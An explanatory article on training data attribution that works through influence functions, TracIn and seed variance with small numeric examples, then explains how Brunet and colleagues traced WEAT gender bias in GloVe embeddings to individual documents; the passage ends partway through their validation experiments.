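# Training data attribution in use: tracing facts in language models, bias in word embeddings and fragile predictions

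## What does it mean to attribute a model's behaviour to its training data?

Training data attribution means estimating how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour of a trained model. The behaviour can be a single classification, a sentence from a language model, or a score computed from the model's internals. Developers use the estimates to debug models and to choose or price training data. The basic ideas come from the statistics of the 1970s and 1980s, when models were small and statisticians worried that one odd data point might distort a result. Attribution is now applied to much larger models. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that runs several attribution methods on language models of up to 110 billion parameters.

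*Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (K and Søgaard, 2021) gives a case small enough to check by hand. A second-hand shop has four chairs, which weigh 3, 8.5, 9 and 9.5 kg and are 60, 85, 90 and 95 cm tall. Someone fits a straight line to predict height from weight. Each chair, a weight paired with a height, is a *training example*. The slope and intercept of the line are the model's *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. A *loss* measures how wrong the model is on one example, and here it is the squared difference between predicted and real height. Training searches for the parameters that minimise the average loss.

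For larger models, the search relies on the *gradient* of the loss. The gradient has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. A small step against the gradient therefore lowers the loss. Neural networks learn by taking many such steps, each on a small batch of examples. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent.

With all four chairs, the line rises by about 5.1 cm per kilogram and predicts a height of 95 cm for a 10 kg chair. When the line is fitted again without the small chair, it rises by 10 cm per kilogram and predicts 100 cm. This 5 cm difference is the small chair's *influence* on the prediction. A training example's influence is the change in a model's behaviour that comes from adding, removing or reweighting that example. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) ask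 more generally what a model would predict if a given training example had been absent.

The direct way to measure a training example's effect is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting the example, retraining the model from scratch and comparing the results. For four chairs, that takes four more fits. Koh and Liang used 55,000 training images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, so measuring the effect of every image would take 55,000 more training runs. Doing the same for every pair of images would take about 1.5 billion. Nobody can do this for a language model, because one run can occupy a large cluster for weeks and the training examples number in the millions or more.

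### Estimating the effect without retraining

Koh and Liang's alternative is the *influence function*, a formula from robust statistics that estimates influence from a model that already exists. Deleting an example is an all-or-nothing change, which is difficult to analyse with calculus, so the derivation varies the example's weight in the average loss instead. It calculates the effect of a very small change in that weight, then assumes that the trend continues all the way to deletion.

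Write $L(z,\theta)$ for the loss on example $z$ when the parameters are $\theta$, and $R(\theta)$ for the average loss over all $n$ training examples. Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimise $R$. Now give $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$. The best parameters become

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z,\theta).$$

Since every example starts with weight $1/n$, setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ removes $z$ altogether.

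At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the new parameters satisfy $\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0$. Call the shift $\Delta = \hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta$ and expand the condition around the old optimum, where $\nabla R$ is itself zero:

$$\epsilon \nabla L(z,\hat\theta) + \left[H + \epsilon \nabla^2 L(z,\hat\theta)\right]\Delta \approx 0.$$

Here $H$ is the *Hessian*, the table of second derivatives of the average loss. It records how sharply the loss curves in each direction of parameter space. For a tiny $\epsilon$ the shift $\Delta$ is tiny too, and the term that multiplies the two together is smaller still. Drop it, solve for $\Delta$, and

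$$\Delta \approx -\epsilon\, H^{-1} \nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

It remains to turn a shift in parameters into a shift in behaviour. Put in $\epsilon = -1/n$ and multiply by the gradient of the loss on the test example in question:

$$\text{change in test loss when } z \text{ is absent} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

A positive result means that the loss would be higher without $z$, so $z$ was helping. Such an example is usually called a *proponent*, which is a training example that an attribution method ranks as favouring a given output. An *opponent* is one that it ranks as counting against the output. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced both terms in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* because they wanted something more neutral than "helpful" and "harmful".

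The gradient on $z$ measures how hard that example still pulls on the parameters when training ends, which is very little if the model already fits the example well. The inverse Hessian measures how little the other examples resist that pull. Koh and Liang showed its effect with a classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left out the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test image of a 7, but when they included it, many of those training images turned out to be harmful.

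### A worked example

Suppose a model is fitted to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. Its single parameter $\theta$ is its guess for any number from the same source. With the loss $\tfrac12(x-\theta)^2$, the best guess is the mean, 4. How would this guess change without the 10?

The gradient of the loss on the 10 is $\theta - x = 4 - 10 = -6$. The Hessian is 1, and $n$ is 4. The formula gives a shift of $\tfrac14 \times 1 \times (-6) = -1.5$, which moves the guess from 4 to 2.5. The exact guess without the 10 is the mean of 1, 2 and 3, which is 2.

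The estimate is off by 0.5 because it drops a term. As the extra weight $\epsilon$ on the 10 varies, the true optimum follows the curve $(4+10\epsilon)/(1+\epsilon)$. The influence function follows the straight line that touches this curve at $\epsilon = 0$, which is $4 + 6\epsilon$. The estimate is therefore *first-order*, meaning that it uses the slope at the starting point and ignores the bend. With half the weight of the 10 removed, the curve is at 3.14 and the line at 3.25. At full removal they are 0.5 apart. The dropped term stands for the curvature that the 10 itself contributed, and keeping it gives exactly 2.

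The error depends on how much of the data one removes. Removing one of $n$ numbers shifts their mean by that number's distance from the mean, divided by $n-1$, but the formula divides by $n$. The estimate therefore falls short by a quarter with four numbers and by a thousandth with a thousand.

The last step of the derivation works the same way. Suppose the model is tested on a new number, 1. Its loss is 4.5 and the gradient there is 3, so the formula predicts that removing the 10 will change the loss by $3 \times (-1.5) = -4.5$. The actual change is $-4$. Both changes are negative, so the 10 was an opponent.

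A real model has many parameters, and the Hessian then accounts for most of the computation. With $p$ parameters it has $p^2$ entries, and inverting it takes on the order of $p^3$ operations. Koh and Liang avoid building the Hessian by computing the product of its inverse and the test gradient once, using an iterative method whose steps each take about as much computation as a gradient. They then compare the result with the gradient of each training example. Later work also compresses the gradients. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) applied influence functions to a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. The amount of computation therefore no longer rules out the method for large models, though its results may still differ from what retraining would show.

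### What the formula takes for granted

The derivation makes three assumptions. The average loss must be *convex*, or shaped like a bowl, with one lowest point that training reaches from any start. Training must have *converged* to that point, since otherwise the gradient is not zero and the first line of the algebra above fails. And the change must be *small*, or the straight line will no longer be close to the curve.

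Logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability, satisfies the first two when trained with a penalty on large weights. Koh and Liang trained one on the 55,000 MNIST images. They then took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on a misclassified test image and retrained the model without each in turn. The predicted changes closely matched the actual ones.

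Deep networks violate the first two assumptions. Their loss has many low points, and which one training reaches depends on where it started. Engineers also tend to stop training before it reaches any of them, to save computation or to keep the network from memorising its data. The Hessian may then have no usable inverse, so practitioners add a *damping* term, a constant on its diagonal, to make the calculation possible. The third assumption is more plausible, because deleting one example among many thousands seldom changes a network much, but it becomes less so as the number of deleted examples grows.

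Koh and Liang tested how much this matters on a small convolutional network (a standard design for images) that had not converged, and the result was encouraging. Predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But the network had only 2,616 parameters, the test covered only the 100 most influential images, and they "retrained" the network by continuing from the parameters already learned. Basu, Pope and Feizi ran much broader tests in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020). They confirmed that the estimates are generally accurate for linear models, and found that in deep networks the accuracy varies strongly with depth, width and regularisation.

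Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) analysed the mismatch in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* For several kinds of network, they deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and compared the influence estimates with the effect of each deletion, measured in three ways. The first was to retrain from the original starting point. The second was to resume training from the finished network. The third was to optimise an artificial objective that reduces the weight of the deleted example while keeping the parameters, and the predictions on the training data, close to those of the finished network. The correlations for networks trained on MNIST were as follows.

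| Network | Retraining from the start | Resuming from the finished network | Staying close to the finished network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Correlations based on twenty deletions are rough, and most random examples have little influence to detect, which may partly explain why these figures look so much worse than Koh and Liang's. The contrast between the columns is still hard to dismiss. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions in deep networks accurately estimate how the already trained network would change locally if one example were removed, which is a different question from the usual one.

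That defence works for someone looking for mislabelled data, who can use the local answer, as Bae and colleagues point out. But someone who wants to claim that a model would never have behaved this way without a certain document needs the first column, where the formula offers little help. For that claim, a high influence score is a reason to retrain without the document and check.

### Following the training run instead

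TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, begins somewhere else. Over the course of training, the loss on a test example falls from some initial value to some final one, and every step accounts for part of the fall. If each step uses a single training example, one can credit that example with whatever happened to the test loss at that step. The idealised score of training example $z$ for test example $z'$ is the total of these reductions:

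$$\text{TracInIdeal}(z,z') = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \left[\ell(w_t,z') - \ell(w_{t+1},z')\right],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, $w_t$ the parameters at step $t$ and $z_t$ the example in use at that step. Add up the scores of all training examples and the result is exactly the overall fall in the test loss.

In practice training uses batches, and nobody knows at training time which outputs will later need explaining. The workable version needs two approximations. A step of size $\eta$ on $z$ moves the parameters by $-\eta\nabla\ell(w_t,z)$, so to first order it lowers the loss on $z'$ by $\eta\,\nabla\ell(w_t,z)\cdot\nabla\ell(w_t,z')$. The dot multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the products; it comes out positive when a step that helps one example also helps the other. Then, instead of replaying every step, the method uses *checkpoints*, copies of the parameters that developers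 save during training:

$$\text{checkpoint score of } z \text{ for } z' \;=\; \sum_{c} \eta_c \; g_c(z)\cdot g_c(z').$$

The sum runs over the saved checkpoints $c$. The vector $g_c(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$ at the parameters saved in checkpoint $c$, and $\eta_c$ is the step size used in training leading up to that checkpoint. The method does not need the Hessian or require training to have converged. The first approximation was accurate when Garima and colleagues tested it on a small MNIST network, where estimated and actual changes in loss per step correlated at 0.978. The second is looser. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, identifies relying on a few selected checkpoints as a possible source of inaccuracy. The choice of checkpoint also matters. In the MNIST tests, a single checkpoint from the middle of training reproduced the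 fuller scores better than the last checkpoint did, because by the end the loss has flattened and its gradients carry little information.

TracIn is also meant to measure something different from influence functions. Hammoudeh and Lowd explain in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) that other methods define influence through changes to the training set, whereas TracIn keeps the training set fixed and tracks the parameters during training. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) call this a credit-assignment question and contrast it with the counterfactual one.

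TracIn and the influence function can give opposite answers for the same four numbers. Suppose the guess $\theta$ starts at 0 and moves with step size 0.1, and the test number is again 1. A first step on the 10 raises the guess from 0 to 1, and the test loss falls from 0.5 to 0. Once the guess has settled near 4, the same kind of step raises it to 4.6, and the test loss rises from 4.5 to 6.48. TracIn adds up the early benefit and the later harm, so its total depends on the route that training took, whereas the influence function accounts only for the end of training.

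Leave-one-out influence and TracIn also treat duplicates differently. If a training set holds two copies of a document, deleting one changes almost nothing, because the model still trains on the other. Leave-one-out influence is therefore close to zero for each copy, while TracIn credits both. Garima and colleagues regard this as a flaw in the counterfactual question, but one could equally defend the question and accept that removing one copy makes almost no difference. Web text is full of near-copies, so the choice matters in practice for language models.

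To compare the methods, Garima and colleagues deliberately mislabelled a tenth of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then ranked every image by its influence on its own loss, on the theory that the training example that most reduces a mislabelled image's loss is the image itself. The first fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, while the first fifth of the influence-function ranking contained less than half. This is good evidence that TracIn helps with cleaning data, but the experiment did not measure whether TracIn predicts the result of retraining.

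### The same data can give different models

A deep network depends on a *random seed* as well as on its training data. The seed is the number that starts the computer's random number generator, and it fixes both the network's random starting parameters and the random order in which it goes through the data. Training on the same data with a different seed therefore produces a different network, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that one dataset produces one model.

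Fixing only some of the sources of randomness in training may not reduce the variation between runs much. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports experiments that varied the starting parameters, the order of the data and the random alterations of the images, together and separately, with 4,000 training runs per setting. After one pass through the data, varying any one of these gave 25 to 40% less variance in accuracy than varying all three. After 64 passes, varying any one gave as much variance as varying all three.

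A network retrained without an example will differ from the original partly because the example is gone and partly because small disturbances change the course of training, so not all of the difference can be attributed to the example. K and Søgaard measured the problem on 1,000 images of handwritten 0s and 1s. They calculated leave-one-out influence for every training image, using the same starting parameters with and without the image, and then repeated the calculation from other starting parameters. The two sets of scores barely correlated (0.043). Influence functions did no better. TracIn's checkpoint scores reached 0.782, but consistent scores aren't necessarily correct. If the real effect of an example changes from seed to seed, a method that gives the same score every time is overconfident.

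That last point comes from Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*. For each pair of a training and a test image, they took 50 samples of the trained network (ten random starts, five late checkpoints each), with and without the training image, and tested whether the average effect differed from zero. The usual standard is a p-value below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce so large an effect less than one time in twenty. The average p-value was 0.331 for a set of 150 digits and 0.692 for 500 CIFAR-10 images. When they fixed the starting parameters and varied only the batches, the average for the digits fell to 0.025. Most of the experiments had some pairs whose effect was clearly distinguishable from noise, but these were rare, and Nguyen and colleagues advise trusting attribution only for those. Their datasets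 were tiny because they had to retrain so often. Each example matters less in a larger dataset, so there is little reason to expect the signal from a single example to be stronger there.

K and Søgaard recommend averaging scores over several trained models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) goes further and redefines influence. In this paper, a dataset determines a distribution of possible models, and an example's influence is the change in that distribution when the example is removed. An average can miss such a change. For example, in one demonstration, deleting a certain data point barely moved the average prediction but made predictions vary far more from run to run. The paper also derives the influence function without assuming convexity, as an approximation to differentiating through a very long training run. This derivation supports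 using the formula in deep learning, which the original could not. But the formula now describes a tendency across many possible runs, and the deployed model is a single draw from that distribution.

Researchers apply these ideas in three ways. Word embeddings are tables that give each word one vector, learned from the words it occurs near, and researchers estimate how much each document in the training text adds to a measured bias in them. For classifiers, they look for the smallest set of training examples whose removal before training would reverse a decision. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (Yang, Jain and Wallace, 2023) proposes the size of this set as a measure of how robust the decision is. For language models, researchers try to find the training examples that taught a model a particular fact, a task Akyürek and colleagues named *fact tracing*.

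## How can bias in a word embedding be traced to individual documents?

Word embeddings are simple enough to trace a document's effect from its text to a bias score. The vectors come from counts of which words occur near each other, and removing a document subtracts its counts. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018), Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues use this to estimate how much each document in a corpus adds to a measured bias.

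Embeddings of this kind give a word the same vector in every sentence, whereas newer language models adjust the vector to the context. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) write in *A New Pair of GloVes* that these embeddings remain useful where data or computing power is scarce and where researchers want an interpretable model. Any bias in the vectors can pass into the programs that use them. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) imagine a deliberately crude program that rates film reviews by adding up how close each word lies to pleasant and unpleasant words. In the embedding they tested, European American names lie closer to the pleasant words than African American names do, so changing an actor's name would change the rating of an otherwise identical sentence.

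### From text to counts

Brunet and colleagues worked with GloVe (Global Vectors), which Pennington, Socher and Manning introduced in *GloVe* (2014). Its training has two stages, and only the first processes the text directly.

That first stage builds a *co-occurrence matrix* $X$, a table with one row and one column for every word in the vocabulary. The cell $X_{ij}$ records how often word $j$ occurs within a fixed window around word $i$, which Pennington and colleagues usually set at ten words on either side. Two words $d$ positions apart add $1/d$ to their cell, so closer pairs count for more. The sentence "She taught physics" adds 1 to the cell for "taught" and "physics" and ½ to the cell for "she" and "physics".

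The counts add up across documents. If $X^{(k)}$ is the table for document $k$ alone, the table for the whole corpus, $X$, is the sum of all the $X^{(k)}$, and the table without document $k$ is $X - X^{(k)}$. This subtraction is exact and takes almost no computation. Working out how it changes the vectors is harder.

### From counts to vectors

Raw counts mostly reflect how common a word is. Pennington and colleagues argue that ratios of probabilities capture meaning better, and they illustrate this with "ice" and "steam" in a corpus of six billion words. "Solid" is 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", while for "gas" the ratio is 0.085. The ratio is close to 1 for "water" (1.36), which is related to both words, and for "fashion" (0.96), which is related to neither.

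GloVe is designed so that differences between vectors reproduce such ratios. Since a logarithm turns a ratio into a difference, the model tries to satisfy

$$w_i \cdot u_j + b_i + c_j \approx \log X_{ij}$$

for every pair of words that occur together. Here $w_i$ is the vector of word $i$, and $u_j$ is a separate *context vector* that represents word $j$ in its role as a neighbour. The numbers $b_i$ and $c_j$ are *bias terms*, a technical name that has nothing to do with prejudice. They absorb the fact that some words are common and therefore have high counts with everything. If the fit were perfect, the difference between the vectors for "ice" and "steam", multiplied by the context vector for "solid", would come to $\log 8.9$, or about 2.2. With "fashion" in place of "solid" it would come to nearly zero.

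A perfect fit is out of reach, because the table has far more cells than the model has parameters. GloVe therefore minimises the weighted squared error over all $V$ words in the vocabulary:

$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{V}\sum_{j=1}^{V} f(X_{ij})\left(w_i\cdot u_j + b_i + c_j - \log X_{ij}\right)^2, \qquad f(x) = \min\!\left(\left(\tfrac{x}{100}\right)^{0.75},\, 1\right).$$

The weight $f$ keeps unreliable counts from dominating. A cell with a count of 1 gets a weight of 0.03, a cell with a count of 10 gets 0.18, and cells with counts of 100 or more get 1. Empty cells get a weight of zero and drop out, so training never takes the logarithm of zero. Dropping them also greatly reduces computation, since 75 to 95% of the cells are empty.

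Training adjusts all four sets of parameters together. When the window is symmetric, a word's two vectors play equivalent roles and differ only because they start from different random values. Pennington and colleagues add them to get the final embedding. Brunet and colleagues use $w$ alone, which suits their method because it later holds the context vectors fixed.

### Scoring the bias

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) adapts the Implicit Association Test, a psychological experiment in which people sort words into paired categories as fast as they can. Psychologists take a faster response to mean that the person associates the two categories. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues replaced response time with *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two word vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite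 directions.

WEAT needs two lists of target words and two lists of attribute words. In the gender test that Brunet and colleagues use, the targets are eight science words $S$ (among them "physics", "nasa" and "astronomy") and eight arts words $T$ (among them "poetry", "dance" and "novel"). The attributes are eight male words $M$ and eight female words $F$, such as "he", "brother", "she" and "sister". Each target word $c$ first gets an association score, which is its average similarity to the male words minus its average similarity to the female words:

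$$g(c) = \operatorname*{mean}_{m \in M}\cos(w_c, w_m) - \operatorname*{mean}_{f \in F}\cos(w_c, w_f).$$

The bias score of the embedding, known as the effect size, compares the two target lists:

$$B(w) = \frac{\operatorname*{mean}_{s\in S} g(s) - \operatorname*{mean}_{t \in T} g(t)}{\operatorname*{std\,dev}_{c \in S\cup T} g(c)}.$$

Suppose there are only two science words, with associations of 0.3 and 0.1, and two arts words, with associations of −0.1 and −0.3. The science words average 0.2 and the arts words −0.2, a gap of 0.4. Dividing this gap by the standard deviation of the four numbers, about 0.258, gives an effect size of about 1.55. This is a high score. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues give the maximum as 2, but four target words can reach only 1.73 with the sample standard deviation that Brunet and colleagues use.

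Caliskan-Islam and colleagues measured an effect size of 1.24 for the science and arts test in a GloVe embedding trained on 840 billion words and symbols from the web. They warn against comparing WEAT effect sizes with those from the psychological test, whose subjects are people rather than words. The score is also purely relative. In the example, subtracting 0.5 from all four associations would put every word closer to the female list but leave the effect size at 1.55.

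"Bias" here covers any such tilt, whether or not it misrepresents the world. In a related test, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues scored fifty occupation names by their association with female words. The scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in each job, according to United States labour statistics. A document may therefore raise a WEAT score by reporting accurately on a profession that employs few women.

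### What one document contributes

Brunet and colleagues define the *differential bias* of a document as the bias score of the embedding minus the score after someone removes the document and retrains:

$$\Delta_k B = B(w) - B(\tilde w),$$

where $\tilde w$ is the embedding learned from the corpus without document $k$. A positive value means that the document was pushing the score up. The sign is the reverse of the one in the influence function above, which gives the value without the example minus the value with it.

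In the four-word example, suppose the first science word's association would be −0.1 instead of 0.3 without a certain document. The science words would then average 0, the gap would shrink to 0.2 and the standard deviation would fall to 0.163. The effect size would be about 1.22, so the document's differential bias is about 0.32. The effect size falls by only about a fifth, although the gap halves, because the four associations are also closer together.

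The definition works equally well for a paragraph, or for all the articles by one author, as long as the part is small compared with the corpus. The retraining makes it impractical. The larger of the two corpora that Brunet and colleagues used contains 1,412,846 *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007, with a vocabulary of 213,687 words. In *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*, Vallebueno, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GloVe on a different corpus with a vocabulary of about the same size, and each run took around 40 minutes on a workstation with 48 processor cores. At that speed, retraining once for each article would take more than a century.

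### Why the general formula was too slow

The influence function estimates the effect of deleting a training example without retraining. It can't be applied directly to documents in GloVe's corpus, because GloVe trains on the table of co-occurrence counts, where a document has no entry of its own. Removing a document lowers some of the counts in many rows.

Brunet and colleagues therefore treat each row of the table as a training example, so that removing a document *edits* several examples and deletes none. Koh and Liang had already derived a formula for this case. An edit from $z$ to $\tilde z$ amounts to taking weight away from the old version and giving it to the new one, so the parameters shift by approximately

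$$-\frac{1}{n} H^{-1}\left[\nabla L(\tilde z, \hat\theta) - \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)\right].$$

The edit does not have to be tiny, which matters because text cannot be changed by infinitesimal amounts. When an edit changes several rows, Brunet and colleagues add up the differences in gradient.

The size of the Hessian $H$ remains a problem. Each word has two vectors of $D$ numbers and two bias terms, so the embedding has $2V(D+1)$ parameters. With 200-dimensional vectors, the *New York Times* embedding has about 86 million parameters, and its Hessian would have more than seven thousand trillion entries. Koh and Liang's iterative method never builds the Hessian, but its running time grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of training examples, which is about 18 trillion for this embedding's 213,687 rows. Brunet and colleagues concluded from their analysis and some initial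 experiments that the method would be too slow.

Another difficulty is that Koh and Liang's shortcut of solving only once, for the test gradient, gives only a first-order estimate of the change in the WEAT score. Recomputing WEAT from the new word vectors would require solving again for each document.

### One small problem per word

Brunet and colleagues get around this by treating the context vectors $u$ and the bias terms $b$ and $c$ as constants when they estimate the effect of a removal. The original training still adjusts all the parameters.

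With those constants fixed, the errors in row $i$ depend on a single word vector, $w_i$. Changing the vector for "physics" has no effect on how well the model fits the row for "poetry". The second derivatives that link two different words are therefore all zero, and the Hessian splits into separate blocks along its diagonal, one for each word:

$$H_i = \sum_{j} 2 f(X_{ij})\, u_j u_j^{\top}.$$

In the *New York Times* embedding each block has 200 rows and 200 columns, which a computer inverts in a moment. Write $G_i(X)$ for the gradient of row $i$'s squared error with respect to $w_i$:

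$$G_i(X) = \sum_{j} 2 f(X_{ij})\left(w_i\cdot u_j + b_i + c_j - \log X_{ij}\right)u_j.$$

With $\tilde X = X - X^{(k)}$ as the table without the document, the estimated new vector is

$$\tilde w_i \approx w_i - H_i^{-1}\left[G_i(\tilde X) - G_i(X)\right].$$

For example, suppose the vectors are one-dimensional and "physics" has only two neighbours, "he" with a count of 400 and "she" with a count of 100. Their context vectors are 1 and −1, and the bias terms are set so that the model fits both counts exactly. The vector for "physics" is then half the logarithm of 400/100, or 0.69. Now suppose we remove a document that supplied 200 of the 400 co-occurrences with "he".

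The model's prediction for that cell is now too high by $\log 2$, or 0.69, so the gradient rises from zero to $2 \times 0.69 = 1.39$. Both cells have a weight of 1, so the block is $2(1^2 + (-1)^2) = 4$. The formula lowers the vector by $1.39/4$, to 0.35. The exact answer is half the logarithm of 200/100, which is also 0.35.

The agreement arises because, with everything else held constant, the error is a quadratic function of $w_i$, and a single step of this kind lands exactly on the minimum of a quadratic. Vallebueno and colleagues use the same fact, that each word vector solves an ordinary weighted least-squares problem given the context vectors and bias terms. Apart from the frozen constants, the formula is inexact for a converged embedding only because $H_i$ uses the weights from before the removal. Those weights change when a count is below 100, which makes the step slightly too long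 or too short. But using the old weights keeps a word's block the same whichever document one removes, so it needs inverting only once for the whole corpus.

WEAT saves even more work, because it depends on very few words. The gender test uses 32, so the other 213,655 vectors in the *New York Times* embedding do not affect the score at all. The full procedure is short:

1. Train GloVe on the whole corpus and compute the WEAT score.
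2. Count the co-occurrences in one document and subtract them from the table.
3. For each WEAT word that appears in the document, estimate the new vector with the formula above. Leave all other vectors as they are.
4. Compute WEAT again with the new vectors and subtract the result from the original score.
5. Put the document back and go on to the next.

GloVe's results vary with the random seed, so Brunet and colleagues apply these steps to ten embeddings trained with different seeds and average each document's ten estimates.

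A document can receive a score without mentioning both science and gender. An article that contains "she" but none of the science or arts words still changes the row for "she", and therefore the similarity between "she" and every target word. The method captures these indirect effects because it uses whole rows of the table, including all the neighbours that are not WEAT words.

The differential bias of a set of documents is not exactly the sum of its documents' individual values, because neither the logarithm in the loss nor the WEAT formula is linear. Brunet and colleagues found the sum to be close in practice, but to estimate the effect of removing a set, they subtract the counts for all its documents at once and redo the calculation.

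### What the shortcut gives up

Because the method holds the context vectors fixed, it misses any influence a document has through them. For example, it gives a differential bias of exactly zero to an article on observatories that uses "telescope" and "galaxy" but none of the 32 WEAT words. Retraining without the article would slightly shift the context vectors of "telescope" and "galaxy", which would in turn shift the vector of the WEAT word "astronomy", because it often occurs near both.

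Freezing the bias terms causes a different error. If removing some documents halves every count in a word's row, the word becomes rarer but still occurs near the same neighbours in the same proportions. In full retraining, the word's own bias term could fall by $\log 2$ and leave its vector almost unchanged. With the bias term frozen, the vector changes instead, so the estimate will usually show a shift in meaning when only the word's frequency has dropped. This hardly matters for a common word and a single article, but it matters more for a rare word or when a large set of documents is removed.

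The blocks also need enough data to be invertible. A word must have at least as many distinct neighbours as the vectors have dimensions, or some directions in the block will carry no information. Vallebueno and colleagues faced a slightly stricter version of this requirement when they used the same blocks to estimate the uncertainty of each word vector. In the *New York Times* corpus, they could calculate this for 96% of words with 50-dimensional vectors but only 36% with 300-dimensional ones. Everyday words such as "he" and "art" have enough neighbours, but unusual surnames may not, which would be a problem for tests that rely on them.

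Finally, the formula assumes that training has converged, so that each trained vector is the least-squares solution given the others. When Carlson and colleagues retrained GloVe on newer text, they compared the trained vectors with the least-squares solutions while choosing a minimum word frequency for the vocabulary. The two agreed best when the vocabulary included only words that occurred at least 20 times. The same comparison would take little compute to run before tracing bias in a new embedding.

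Vallebueno and colleagues call the simplification reasonable and note that similar assumptions are becoming standard for models with many parameters. They also list uncertainty in the context vectors and bias terms among their method's omissions. Algebra alone cannot show how much the omission matters for WEAT, so Brunet and colleagues compared their estimates with retrained embeddings.

### The bias gradient

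There is another way to reach the same quantity, which starts from the table of counts. Instead of asking what happens when a document disappears, one can ask how much the bias score would change if a single cell of the table rose slightly. Brunet and colleagues call the full set of answers the *bias gradient*. By the chain rule, it combines the effect of the counts on the vectors with the effect of the vectors on the score:

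$$\nabla_X B = \nabla_w B \;\nabla_X w.$$

Software can compute $\nabla_w B$ automatically from the WEAT formula. Brunet and colleagues obtain $\nabla_X w$ by differentiating their estimate of the new word vector, so this method relies on the same frozen constants. The result has as many cells as the co-occurrence matrix, about 46 billion for the *New York Times* vocabulary, but every cell outside the 32 rows for WEAT words is zero.

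Once this table exists, estimating a document's differential bias takes only multiplication and addition:

$$\Delta_k B \approx \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \frac{\partial B}{\partial X_{ij}}\, X^{(k)}_{ij}.$$

The bias gradient also shows which pairs of words raise or lower the score most, which a ranking of documents does not. A large positive value in the cell for "astronomy" and "his" would mean that each further co-occurrence of the two adds noticeably to the measured bias. The derivative exists only where the co-occurrence count is above zero, so the gradient can describe the effect of removing any text but cannot predict the effect of adding text in which two words co-occur for the first time.

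The faster method adds a second straight-line approximation. In the one-dimensional example, the vector for "physics" is half the logarithm of the ratio of the two counts, and its slope at a count of 400 is 1/800. Removing 200 co-occurrences therefore gives a predicted fall of 0.25, from 0.69 to 0.44, but the true new value is 0.35. The procedure with new vectors gave the correct value because it put the new counts into the logarithm.

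WEAT itself can be even less linear. In the four-word example, lowering the first science word's association from 0.3 to −0.1 cut the effect size from 1.55 to 1.22. But lowering it only to 0.2 raises the effect size to 1.58, because the standard deviation at first shrinks faster than the gap. The slope at the starting point therefore has the wrong sign for the larger change, and a gradient estimate would give the document a differential bias of about −0.15 when the true value is 0.32. One article among a million will rarely move a word that far. For large sets of documents, or for rare words that depend on a handful of articles, recomputing WEAT from the new vectors is safer, which is how Brunet and colleagues estimate differential bias in their experiments.

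Later work applied the gradient idea to embeddings that learn from running text, without a co-occurrence matrix. *Cross-Loss Influence Functions to Explain Deep Network Representations* (2020) replaces the test loss in the ordinary influence function with the absolute value of the WEAT effect size, so an example counts as harmful if it increases the bias in either direction. The training gradient comes from the skip-gram loss, which measures how well a word's vector predicts its neighbours. Like the bias gradient, the result is a first-order estimate, and the standard deviation in WEAT can distort the estimate in the same way.

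## How well did the tracing of bias work, and which documents did it find?

Brunet and colleagues compared their estimates with real retraining on two corpora, Simple English Wikipedia (29,344 articles and 17 million words) and the *New York Times* corpus (1.4 million articles and 976 million words). On each corpus they used two bias tests. One was the science and arts gender test. The other compares how close 25 musical instruments and 25 weapons lie to pleasant and unpleasant words, an association that few people would call harmful.

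### Why they removed articles in sets

The most direct check, deleting one article and retraining to see whether the score changes as predicted, is impractical because the score varies too much with the random seed. Ten embeddings trained on the full *New York Times* text, differing only in their seeds, had gender effect sizes that averaged 1.14 with a standard deviation of 0.124, or 11% of the average. The article with the largest estimated effect shifts the score by only about 0.5%. Detecting a shift that small at two standard errors would require training about 3,500 embeddings with the article and 3,500 without it. Fixing the seed would not solve the problem, because training is fully repeatable only on a single processor thread, which would have made the experiments far too slow.

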